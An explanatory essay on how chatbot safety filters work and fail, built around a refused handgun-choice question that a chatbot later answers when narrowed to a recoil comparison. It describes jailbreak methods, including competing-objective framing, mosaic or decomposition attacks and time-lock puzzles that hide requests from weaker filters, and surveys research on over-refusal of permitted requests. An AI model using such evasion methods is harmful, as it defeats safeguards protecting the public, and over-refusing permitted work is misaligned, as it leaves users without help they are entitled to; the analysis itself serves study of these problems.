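# Rephrasing refused requests to get past chatbot safety filters, with the self-defence firearm question as an example

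## How chatbots refuse, and the self-defence firearm question

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages using a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text plausibly. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar services set rules on what their chatbots may help with. When a request appears to break these rules, the chatbot usually refuses it. Some users then rephrase the request or ask for a smaller part of it, and sometimes the chatbot answers.

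When a chatbot refuses a request but answers a rephrased version, the user may have obtained something dangerous that the company wanted to withhold, or the new wording may have corrected a mistaken refusal of a harmless question. The two cases look alike on the screen, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what produces a refusal. Usually, several parts of a chatbot service can produce one. "Safety filter" is the collective name for these parts, which decide whether to allow a request or an answer. Developers may train them into the model or run them as separate programs beside it.

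### The layers that can stop a request

Companies publish few details of how they arrange these parts. OpenAI's April 2026 statement, *Our commitment to community safety*, names most of the parts that matter for a question about weapons, but it covers only OpenAI's service.

The crudest layer is a keyword filter, which checks a message against a list of words or phrases and reacts to a match. OpenAI lists blocklists among its tools, along with the related technique of hash-matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of a file with those of known forbidden material. Because a keyword filter matches only characters, it can flag a photographer who wants to "shoot" a wedding, and it misses any threat that contains no listed word.

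An intent classifier is a program that estimates from the text what the user means to do. Developers train it on messages that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It gives each new message a score, and the service blocks or flags any message that scores above a threshold the company chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold can catch every harmful message without also catching some harmless ones. Classifiers cope with paraphrase much better than word lists do, but the score measures resemblance to messages that the labellers thought harmful, which is not the same as intent. The campaign group Everytown uses apt wording when it says that its chatbot on gun violence and gun policy will not answer questions that "seem" to be seeking to evade gun laws.

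Developers choose how much text the classifier receives. A classifier that receives only the latest message will miss anything that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that one message can look harmless while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, looks more worrying.

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers give the model many example requests, some paired with a refusal and some with an answer, and adjust its internal numbers until its replies follow the pattern. The model learns a tendency to refuse certain kinds of request. It contains no list of banned requests that anyone could look up, and it may either refuse or answer a request unlike any of the examples. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It trains them to answer neutral questions asked for factual,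 historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out operational content, meaning instructions, code or plans that someone could act on. Because the model's input includes the conversation so far and any standing instructions from the company, it has more context than a word list or a single-message classifier, but it cannot check what users write about themselves.

A service can also check the answer with a second program, which examines the model's draft before the user sees it, or while it is appearing, and stops it if it contains forbidden material. The question hardly matters, because bomb-making instructions are recognisable however innocent the request looked. The check is much less useful when the answer is ordinary information that only a few people would misuse, because nothing in the draft shows who will read it. OpenAI's statement describes no separate check of this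 kind.

Account enforcement is slower and considers the most context. At OpenAI, automated tools flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then review the messages, their context and the user's behaviour over time. Staff can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, and if they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. OpenAI says it keeps people involved because automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. The process is becoming more automated, however. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

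One weakness of enforcement is that much of it happens after the chatbot has answered. It also depends on someone acting on the flags. Fortune (2026) described a lawsuit by the father of a Florida man who killed himself after long involvement with Gemini. The suit alleges that Google flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it.

Services differ considerably in which layer blocks a request. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, put the same request to four popular chatbots in May and June 2026. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, ChatGPT fell in between, and Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start. A block that early suggests a filter in front of the model. Claude's refusals could have come from training, a separate program or both, and an outsider usually cannot tell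 which.

Asking a chatbot why it refused does not help explain the refusal. In *When AI Rejects Your Questions*, Bryson recounts asking whether anyone had published a paper on a particular laboratory technique and receiving a two-sentence refusal. When he asked why, the chatbot gave a fluent explanation, saying that three technical terms had together triggered an automatic filter against biological weapons. The explanation may be correct, but a language model will generate a plausible story about a filter whether or not it has any record of what the filter did. Bryson had also already told the chatbot that the refusal was a mistake, partly to make it agreeable.

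### The firearm exchange

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which handgun to buy to protect a home, and a strict filter blocks the request. The person then asks how two common calibres (sizes of ammunition) compare in recoil, the backward kick of a gun when it fires, and the chatbot answers.

The exchange is an illustration and does not depend on chatbots generally refusing the handgun question. Scattered reports of how they treat adults conflict. In a firearms forum thread from about 2025, *My very first AI use… ChatGPT and CC/SD gun choices*, 911Boss described asking ChatGPT for the best guns for concealed carry and self-defence. In about two seconds, it named nine pistols with their weights and capacities and advised him to train with whichever one he chose.

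The closest case to the refusal in the example comes from Bearing Arms' *Lott* (2024), a post on a gun-rights site. The writer asked two chatbots whether an AR-15, a common semi-automatic rifle, is effective for self-defence. Gemini replied, "I'm a text-based AI, and that is outside of my capabilities." Microsoft's Copilot said yes and gave reasons. The writer asked about the rifle's suitability, not for a recommendation, and did not report rewording the question for Gemini. The post is also two and a half years old, which is a long time in this field.

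In the autumn of 2026, users again complained of refusals, this time over gun advertising. Knighton (2026), in *Did OpenAI Change What ChatGPT Will and Won't Do Because of Everytown?*, relays an Ohio gun shop's account that ChatGPT had written whole advertising campaigns for it but declined that October to write one for a gold-plated pistol. Knighton, who writes about guns for a living and uses ChatGPT heavily, adds that it had never refused him. JPFO's *ChatGPT Refused AmmoLand Gun Deal Post One Day After Everytown’s AI Report* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused a request from the gun news site AmmoLand for a post about a rifle on sale, five days after completing one about ammunition.

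Both accounts suggest that OpenAI gave in to Everytown, which had just published recommendations for AI companies. The timing is weak evidence for this, because AmmoLand's two requests concerned different products, chatbots can answer the same request differently on different tries, and the refusal came on the day OpenAI revised its *Commerce policies* (2026). AmmoLand reports that those policies exclude firearms from OpenAI's shopping features, but they govern product listings, not chat replies. A shop's request for advertising copy also differs from a householder's question about self-defence firearms.

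The subject of guns does not trigger refusals by itself. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected to the opinions that chatbots readily gave in response to a survey on gun policy in December 2025. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports stricter limits for teenagers, which apply even when a question "appears harmless". Chatbots may refuse the handgun question when an adult asks it, but how often they do so is unknown.

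### What each layer has to go on

A keyword filter would probably match "handgun" in the handgun question, and perhaps "buy" nearby. The recoil question might contain neither word. The filter stops both questions if the company's list includes the names of calibres, but only the handgun question if the list is limited to words for weapons. Because the filter only checks for listed words, neither result shows how dangerous a question is.

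The handgun question combines a weapon, a purchase and a possible confrontation with another person. Many of the messages that labellers marked as harmful will have had the same elements, so an intent classifier with a strict threshold may block it. The recoil question resembles a query from a hobbyist or a physics student, and it passes easily if the classifier scores each message separately. If the classifier scores the whole conversation, the refused question counts too, and the score may still exceed the threshold. Two companies using the same classifier could therefore get opposite results for the same question if only one of them includes the earlier messages.

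Oddly, the chatbot refused the handgun question, in which the user gave a lawful reason, protecting a home, but answered the recoil question, in which they gave no reason. Because the filter reacts to signs of weapon-buying, the user got an answer after revealing less about their purpose.

Refusal training affects how the model responds to both the original request and the rephrased one that follows its refusal. A strictly trained model has learned from its examples to decline to choose a weapon for someone, but to explain how two physical quantities compare. It can therefore treat the two messages differently without having lost track of the conversation, and the user does ask for less in the second.

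A check on the answer would not have blocked a paragraph on recoil. It would probably not have blocked an answer to the handgun question either, judging by the one on the forum, which reads like a shop catalogue with a reminder about training at the end. The strictness in this example therefore comes entirely from how the filter screens requests, and it withheld a reply about as harmless as the one it allowed.

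The account layer has at most one flag. A reviewer who opened the conversation would see a person asking about home defence and then about recoil, and should dismiss the flag under the process OpenAI describes.

### One message from three people

Three people with new accounts could ask a chatbot the recoil question in exactly the same words. One is a first-time buyer worried about handling the gun, another is a novelist whose character has to fire a pistol and feel the recoil in the wrist, and the third is planning to hurt someone.

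Any filter that takes only the message as its input must treat the three people alike, because identical texts get the same score, and that score falls on one side of the threshold. The filter can answer all three or refuse all three. Chatbots vary their replies at random, so the buyer and the planner might get different wording, but the odds of a refusal are the same for each. More computing power does not help, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes the three people.

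Someone planning an attack may have spent the previous week describing a grudge to the chatbot, and a filter with access to those conversations could use them. But the planner may also have written nothing like that. When a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) posed as a would-be attacker and asked ChatGPT which type of rifle to choose, he never stated a plan to commit murder, because many real attackers take care to conceal theirs. OpenAI also allows for this, saying that its criteria for calling the police are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

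A chatbot's inability to tell the three askers apart does very little harm with the recoil question, because a shop assistant would tell any of them the answer and knowing it doesn't meaningfully help anyone carry out an attack. It becomes a serious problem when the answer is operational content.

### Clarifying, narrowing and disguising

People who reword a refused request do one of three things, and the differences matter more than the word "rephrasing" suggests.

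Clarifying adds true information about what the user wants and why. The person in the example might explain that they are an adult with a licence and that there are children in the house. Bryson clarified by sending the chatbot a link to a published paper on his technique, to show that the subject was open science.

Narrowing means asking for less than before, or for only one technical part of the original request. For example, a user who first asked which handgun to choose might then ask how the recoil of two calibres compares.

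A user who disguises a request changes only how it is described and still wants the content the chatbot refused to give.

Jailbreaking means getting a chatbot to produce content that its rules forbid, for example by disguising that content. Clarifying a request is not jailbreaking, because it helps the chatbot understand the request more accurately and apply its rules better. Honestly narrowing a request is not jailbreaking either, because the user has dropped the part that led to the refusal.

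The word "honest" is needed because someone can disguise a forbidden request by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces over several messages and then combining the answers. Clarifying also depends on honesty, since a user who falsely claims to be a novelist may type the same sentence as a real one. Whether a rewording clarifies or disguises a request therefore depends on facts about the person that the filter doesn't have.

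Lying to a chatbot is a jailbreak only if the chatbot's rules forbid the content requested. A buyer who pretends to be a novelist to learn about recoil has not jailbroken the chatbot, because it would have given anyone the same information.

### A filter beaten, or a mistake put right

A false refusal, the counterpart of a jailbreak, occurs when a chatbot refuses a request that its provider's own rules allow. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the company's rules for its models' behaviour in 2024, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists some, and the response marked as wrong is "I can't help with that." OpenAI decided that the shopkeeper should have the list even though a thief could also use it. Researchers have since measured how often chatbots make false refusals.

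Whether the refusal in the firearm example was false depends on the rules, and OpenAI's are unclear on this point. In early December 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to the large AI companies asking for stronger safeguards against gun violence. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they complained that OpenAI's policies never mention firearms and only vaguely prohibit using ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use". Procurement means buying, so read literally, the policy covers a householder choosing a legal pistol, and the refusal was correct.

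The literal reading is probably too broad, since it would also cover a farmer asking how to clean a shotgun. The company's other texts focus on preventing violence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set a red line that its models should never facilitate critical and severe harms such as acts of violence, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that the document was meant to cover every reason OpenAI intends a model to refuse. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. On this narrower reading, helping an adult choose a lawful handgun breaks no rule, so this was a false refusal.

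Even the groups pressing for tighter limits do not ask chatbots to refuse the self-defence question. The prosecutors want chatbots to block certain information, including how to modify a gun illegally, buy one without a background check or build one that nobody can trace. They also want a "crisis protocol" that a user cannot undo by reframing the conversation, but it would start only when a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. *Putting a Thumb on One Side of the Debate* (Huffman, 2026) quotes and criticises Everytown's recommendations, which would have chatbots point first-time buyers to training courses, tell new owners about locked storage and describe ways of defending a home without a gun. A chatbot could follow these recommendations without recommending a particular pistol, but it would have to answer the buyer rather than refuse outright.

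If the chatbot was wrong to refuse, the answer about recoil only partly fixed the problem, because the user wanted help with a choice and got one relevant fact. Clarifying the request might have helped them more, if the filter could take the new information into account.

Even if the rules forbid recommending a firearm, a user who gets an answer about recoil has beaten the filter only if that answer gives away some of what the rules are meant to withhold. The strongest argument that it does is that the user can go on to ask about weight, price and reliability, and so piece together the recommendation the chatbot refused to give. It is hard to see what harm this does when any gun shop will recommend a handgun over the counter. But when the secret is how to build a weapon, the danger is that a user can piece together the method from answers that look harmless, and a filter that judges each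 message separately cannot prevent this.

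## Theory: why words and stated intent do not settle whether a request is harmful

Some of the failures that let a reworded request through come from how a company trained its chatbot, and better training could fix them. Others would affect any filter that has only text to work with. Since 2023, computer scientists have tried to work out which failures are which. Their arguments range from a plausible account of training to formal proofs, and the proofs rest on assumptions that matter a good deal when applied to an ordinary question about handguns.

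### Two ways refusal training can fail

The best-known account comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two failure modes.

They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text as people would write it, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a user can word a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. The training to be helpful then conflicts with the training to refuse, and the chatbot sometimes complies. A stated good purpose, such as teaching or research, can have the same effect.

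The second is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns language from an enormous and varied body of text, but its refusal training uses a much smaller set of examples. The model can therefore process some kinds of text that its refusal training did not cover. When a forbidden request arrives in one of these forms, the model may answer it.

To test the idea, Wei and colleagues used the two principles to design new jailbreaks for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models. The jailbreaks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 from the companies' own safety testing. When the researchers changed only the part of a prompt meant to create the conflict, GPT-4 went back to refusing, which is good evidence that the conflict made the jailbreak work. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so the figures show how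 often refusals failed but are a poor measure of how much dangerous knowledge the models gave out.

Those models are more than three years old, and their success rates are out of date. The explanation has held up better, though nobody has fully confirmed it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it "a prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for the second failure mode from experiments that combined techniques a model could resist individually.

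Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. The conflict comes from what the training rewards, regardless of model size. A larger model also understands more kinds of text that refusal training would have to cover.

Neither failure mode explains the firearm exchange very well. The user who moved on to asking about recoil did not set one instruction against another, and wrote in plain English, which refusal training covers best. The account explains how disguising a request works, but it does not help decide whether the request was harmful.

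### What a filter can decide from meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that a filter that judges texts by their meaning would have limits in principle, even if a company repaired both weaknesses. A computer can always settle a question of form, such as whether a text contains a listed phrase. Questions of meaning, such as whether a text explains how to commit a crime, are harder, and for some of them no general method exists.

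Their first argument concerns computer programs, which chatbots write in large quantities. By Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it will, for instance, destroy files. The same is true of any other behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Running the program does not settle the question either, because it may run forever without destroying any files. Therefore no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless.

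The second argument is that if the user and the model share a code the filter does not know, any innocent-looking answer could be a forbidden one in code. A filter that has to be certain must then block everything or nothing. This assumes that the model can apply the code without mistakes and that the filter examines only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result does not cover a filter that also examines the question, and that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Still, the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the practical problem is hard too.

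*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a filter perfect if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. It shows that, for a chatbot that can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some procedure can determine, for every text, whether the rules forbid it. A perfect filter therefore exists for a list of banned phrases, even if the list expresses what the company wants badly. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it would ever perform a given harmful action, so any filter that blocks all the programs that would must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

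The infinitely many mistakes may all fall on texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter could in principle store the right verdict for every text people are at all likely to encounter and block the rest. It would let nothing forbidden through and would almost never block anything permitted. They also note that a perfect filter exists in principle for any chatbot whose answers have a maximum length, though the proof gives no way of building it. Where they consider messages that lead the reader to do harm, their proof assumes a reader who, unlike a person reading about recoil, carries out any instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory.

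*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) reaches a more sweeping conclusion: for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will evade it. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The proof does not quite establish his conclusion, because the statement it shows to be unprovable is about how short a program could generate a given prompt, not whether the prompt asks for something forbidden. The conclusion also needs at least a requirement that the chatbot remain useful, since a filter that refused everything would stop every prompt.

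His practical point about ambiguity is more convincing. Someone who asks to be shown how people break the encryption that banks use could want history, an academic discussion or instructions. The sentence has all three meanings, so a cleverer reader would not find a single right one.

The handgun question is also hard because its meaning is clear and only the asker's purpose varies. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives a similar example from biology, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Users can invent a purpose, so stated intent is only some evidence, and its strength depends on how often people with bad intentions lie. Rice's theorem has no bearing on this, because the filter lacks a fact about the person.

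### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument applies to filters that check form and to those that check meaning, and it bears directly on narrowing. In what they call a mosaic prompt, a user who knows how the pieces of a forbidden text fit together asks for each piece in a separate conversation and assembles them elsewhere. Every answer may be permitted, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time is never given the complete text.

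There is a precedent in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, where robots may not harm people. A plotter gets around this rule by giving different robots innocent-looking tasks that together poison someone. However carefully each robot checked its own task, it could still have missed the crime.

The argument becomes absurd at its extreme, because the letters of the alphabet are permitted and every forbidden text consists of them. Glukhov and colleagues respond that someone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text and learns nothing from the chatbot. A mosaic is useful only to someone who knows how the pieces fit together but doesn't know what they contain, and whether that is a realistic danger has to be judged case by case.

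The recoil question passes both tests, because a buyer knows how to weigh recoil against price and size but may not know the recoil of a given calibre. Honest narrowing and a mosaic can therefore consist of the same messages under this theory. But the theory shows only that someone can rebuild the whole, which is dangerous when the whole is a set of weapon-building instructions and not when it is a handgun recommendation. Rebuilding the instructions also takes more expertise, because the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to join them.

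Blocking the separate pieces of a harmful request also blocks people who want them for ordinary reasons. Monitoring whole conversations can help if the pieces arrive in the same conversation. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that when attackers and ordinary users look alike even in their history, stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless requests. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) likewise concluded that proper defences would "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users".

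### A filter weaker than the model it guards

A separate program that checks every message has to run quickly and use little computing power, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can leave the filter unable to catch some harmful requests, however it is trained.

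The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which scrambles a message so that nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computation. The puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and spreading the work over many machines does not speed up the solving. If the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not, the model can read a request hidden inside it that the filter cannot.

A filter could easily ban a bare puzzle, because it looks like a string of random digits. The proof therefore hides the puzzle in an ordinary prompt. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices, such as which of two suitable words comes next, and in the proof the puzzle takes the place of those choices. A filter with too little computing time cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from innocent ones, so if it accepts innocent prompts, it must accept this one too.

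The result depends on several assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Innocent prompts vary enough for a puzzle to hide among them.
- Time-lock puzzles really exist. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproved beliefs about which calculations nobody can shorten.
- The model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. Ball and colleagues built such a model on paper to show that one can exist, and they admit that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016 through a flaw that had seemed artificial. This is a fair reason for companies not to rely on a small filter alone, but it does not show that every chatbot has the flaw. A reader might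 wrongly conclude that it does from the title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025).

Ball and colleagues also proved that, in some settings, a program that checks a model's answers cannot recognise harmful ones, even if it has more computing time than the model. The proof again needs a specially built model, and the result matters only where harm is hard to see in the text.

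Very little of this applies to ordinary rewording. In the cryptographic worst case, an expert constructs a prompt whose real content the filter cannot read, whereas the filter can read every word of a question about recoil. More computing power would solve the puzzle that hides the expert's content, but it would not reveal why someone wants to know about recoil. The theorem also establishes only that a certain kind of prompt exists, not how often people who reword a refused question get an answer.

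### Ten dangerous askers in a million

Rates matter more in practice, and a filter with impressive rates can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a request. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot a question about firearms, and 10 of them are planning violence. A filter catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 people who are planning violence and about 10,000 who are not, so about one in 1,100 flagged people is planning violence.

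The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. Before the filter acts, the odds that an asker is dangerous are about 1 to 100,000. The filter flags 90% of dangerous askers and 1% of innocent ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, which still makes them only about 90 to 100,000.

Catching the tenth dangerous person would hardly change this, since only 10 of the 10,010 alarms would then be true. To make half the alarms true, the company would have to cut wrongful flags from 1% to about 0.0009%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about programs that watch computer networks for intruders, and concluded that the rate of false alarms is what limits them.

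The invented rates are close to those of a real product. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety filter and found that it missed about one in nine harmful English cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. But the harmful cases contained signs of harm that the filter could detect, and a handgun question may contain none. If all 10 planners wrote exactly what innocent buyers write, the filter would flag them at the innocent rate of 1% and catch an average of 0.1 planners.

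Now suppose that half the dangerous askers successfully reword their requests after a refusal, while innocent askers accept the refusal and leave. The last column of the table shows what happens if half the innocent askers also reword successfully. Fractions of a person are averages.

| | Nobody rewords | Half the dangerous askers reword | Half of all askers reword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous askers stopped | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
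| Dangerous askers answered | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Innocent askers left without an answer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Innocent askers refused for each dangerous one stopped | 1,100 | 2,200 | 1,100 |

When only dangerous people reword their requests, the filter stops half as many dangerous requests but still refuses just as many harmless ones. The overall error rate barely reflects this, because the filter makes about 10,001 mistakes per million requests before the rewording and about 10,006 after it, which is 1% both times.

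Amer and colleagues give a formula that does reflect the change. The expected loss from one use of a chatbot is at least the product of three factors: the chance that the user is an adversary, the chance that an adversary gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and the harm that answer does. In the example, the first factor stays at 10 in a million and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.55, so the minimum expected loss becomes five and a half times as large, provided the answer does any harm.

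The middle column makes the odd assumption that innocent people never reword a refused question. If that were true, rewording would prove bad intent, and a service that linked each new question to the earlier refusal could identify the dangerous askers with certainty. But real users with harmless questions do reword, as Bryson did when he sent a chatbot the paper on his laboratory technique. If just 1% of the 10,000 wrongly refused people tried again, they would outnumber the dangerous people who reworded by about 100 to 4.5. If half of the 10,000 tried again, a second attempt would add nothing to what the company knew from the first flag.

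A company could pass all the flags to human reviewers. At five minutes each, 10,000 flags would take about 830 hours to review, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the 9 that mattered. Fortune noted in May 2026 that even trained mental health professionals find it hard to predict violence, and chatbot reviewers don't have that training. The harm from a mistaken flag also depends on what follows it. A needless refusal wastes a few minutes, but a suspended account or a report to the police can seriously harm an innocent person.

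Ignoring the flags does not work either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, which studies the same problem in computer security, notes that acting on every alarm is expensive when wrongdoers are rare, but that a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alarms.

### Whether cost and delay are enough

Defenders of filters can reply that a filter need not be perfect, because it may do enough good by making misuse slow and tiresome. NIST took this position in June 2026 when it publicised Vassilev's proof. It quoted him as saying that the goal is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks and issuing updates to block each one.

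Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turned the idea into a method. A company pays testers to get round its safeguards and records how long each harmful answer takes them. It adds time for obstacles such as banned accounts, then compares the total with estimates of how much time would-be misusers are prepared to spend and how much harm they could do without the chatbot. The paper applies the method to a hypothetical company, so it does not measure the value of delay for any real service.

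The reply is a good one for operational content. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice who spends more than two weeks attempting large-scale harm and would need many answers. An obstacle that adds an hour per answer could make that person give up. The benefit shrinks if someone finds a single trick that works on every request, because the misuser then faces the delay only once, and this is why quick updates matter. The 10,000 false alarms would probably shrink too, since far fewer innocent people ask for a working plan than ask about handguns. A company could reasonably accept even 2,200 needless refusals for each dangerous person stopped if the answer might help to kill many people.

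The reply fails for the handgun question. The method counts only the harm that the chatbot adds to what people could already do, and anyone refused a recommendation can get one from a shop assistant or another website within minutes, so the filter can't delay them longer than that. Updates don't help either, because they can only close gaps that let forbidden content through, and the company means to permit the recoil question.

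A refusal may also discourage a nervous first-time gun buyer, who may take it as final, more than someone planning harm, who has a strong reason to try a second and third wording.

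## Laboratory tests of false refusals and what triggers them

The worked example assumed that a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions. In laboratory tests, models have refused between 0% and nearly 100% of harmless requests, depending on the model and the requests. Most of these tests use small models that anyone can download. These models usually run without a keyword filter or an intent classifier, so the results mainly reflect refusal training rather than the other layers of a commercial service.

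### Pairs of safe and unsafe questions

Tests for false refusals use harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, usually because they share an alarming word. Plainly harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, would reveal little because almost any chatbot will answer them. The tests also include questions that a chatbot should refuse, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

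Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023), the first test set designed to identify false refusals. They wrote 250 safe questions of ten types by hand, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one of the safe questions, one version of Meta's Llama 2 explained how, while another called the question "not meaningful" and did not answer. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were too sensitive to certain words and phrases, a problem they called "lexical overfitting". Changing a model's standing instructions altered its behaviour, but not consistently enough to solve the problem.

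Later test sets are much larger because researchers had language models write the questions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists PHTest, with 3,260 questions, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. Nobody can check 80,000 machine-written questions as carefully as 250 handwritten ones, so some that count as harmless may not be.

Researchers also have to decide which replies are refusals. The simplest method is to search each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared this method with the judgement of three human readers on replies to XSTest's 450 questions. Where the readers agreed, phrase matching gave the same verdict 90% of the time, and a classifier trained to detect refusals did so 96% of the time.

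The readers disagreed about roughly 11% of the replies. For instance, when asked how to get rid of bed bugs, a model said it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered some general information. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether that is a refusal, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models may come from how the readers classified the replies.

### How much the model matters

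Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared 16 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was and how offensive a text was. Most prompts asked how a particular kind of person would answer, such as a woman, a Muslim or a physically disabled person. The study used 15 of these personas and nine wordings of each task, and gave every model about 127,000 prompts.

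Refusal rates depended most on the choice of model. On the offensiveness task, a mid-sized Llama 2 model refused 87% of the prompts, an early Llama 3 model 23% and a small Llama 3.2 model 0.1%. The largest Qwen 2.5 model refused none. Newer models did not always refuse less. Google's first Gemma models hardly ever refused, but a mid-sized second-generation model refused 13%.

By late 2026, many leading chatbots may refuse none of XSTest's safe questions, in which case the test can no longer rank them. It still distinguishes between small models that researchers train for experiments, some of which answer fewer than half of those questions. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found rapid improvement in two of the three model families they tested, but their newest models date from 2024, so the results are not a guide to current products.

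After the choice of model, the task had the largest effect on refusals. The average refusal rate was 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. The persona had the next largest effect. Models refused 14.7% of prompts that asked how a Black person would answer, 12.3% for a White person and 4.3% for a man. The study counted all of these refusals as false, but some are defensible, because a model that declines to guess what Black people find offensive has arguably avoided a stereotype.

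Wording had the least influence, but the nine wordings only combined three ways of putting the same question with three ways of asking for the answer. None clarified the request by adding a reason or narrowed it by asking for less, so the result doesn't show that rephrasing a refused question is pointless. Even among these wordings, the way of asking for the answer made a large difference to some models. The early Llama 3 model refused 55% of the offensiveness prompts when it was free to reply at length, more than twice its overall rate.

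### How harmless content becomes a trigger

Refusal training pairs whole requests with refusals, although most of what a harmful request contains is harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but the model may also come to associate refusal with making videos, or with the words "Can you help me". Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers. The resulting refusals spread too far from the training examples, whereas in the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, refusals do not spread far enough.

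To test the idea, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harm from harmful requests in a refusal-training set while keeping everything else. They then checked that GPT-4o would answer each cleaned request, and repeated the process if it would not. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely to fetch them.

GPT-4o then rewrote each cleaned request in three versions, each further from the original meaning. The closest version used different words but kept every person, thing and action. The middle version could drop one of these, and the furthest could drop several, which turned the filing cabinet question into a general one about obtaining documents safely in an office.

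Xue and colleagues trained two models to refuse the original harmful requests, then gave them the harmless ones. For the figures below, refusals made up a fifth of the total training weight, and ordinary answered requests made up the rest.

| Harmless requests refused | Llama 3, before training | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before training | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, otherwise unchanged | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
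| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

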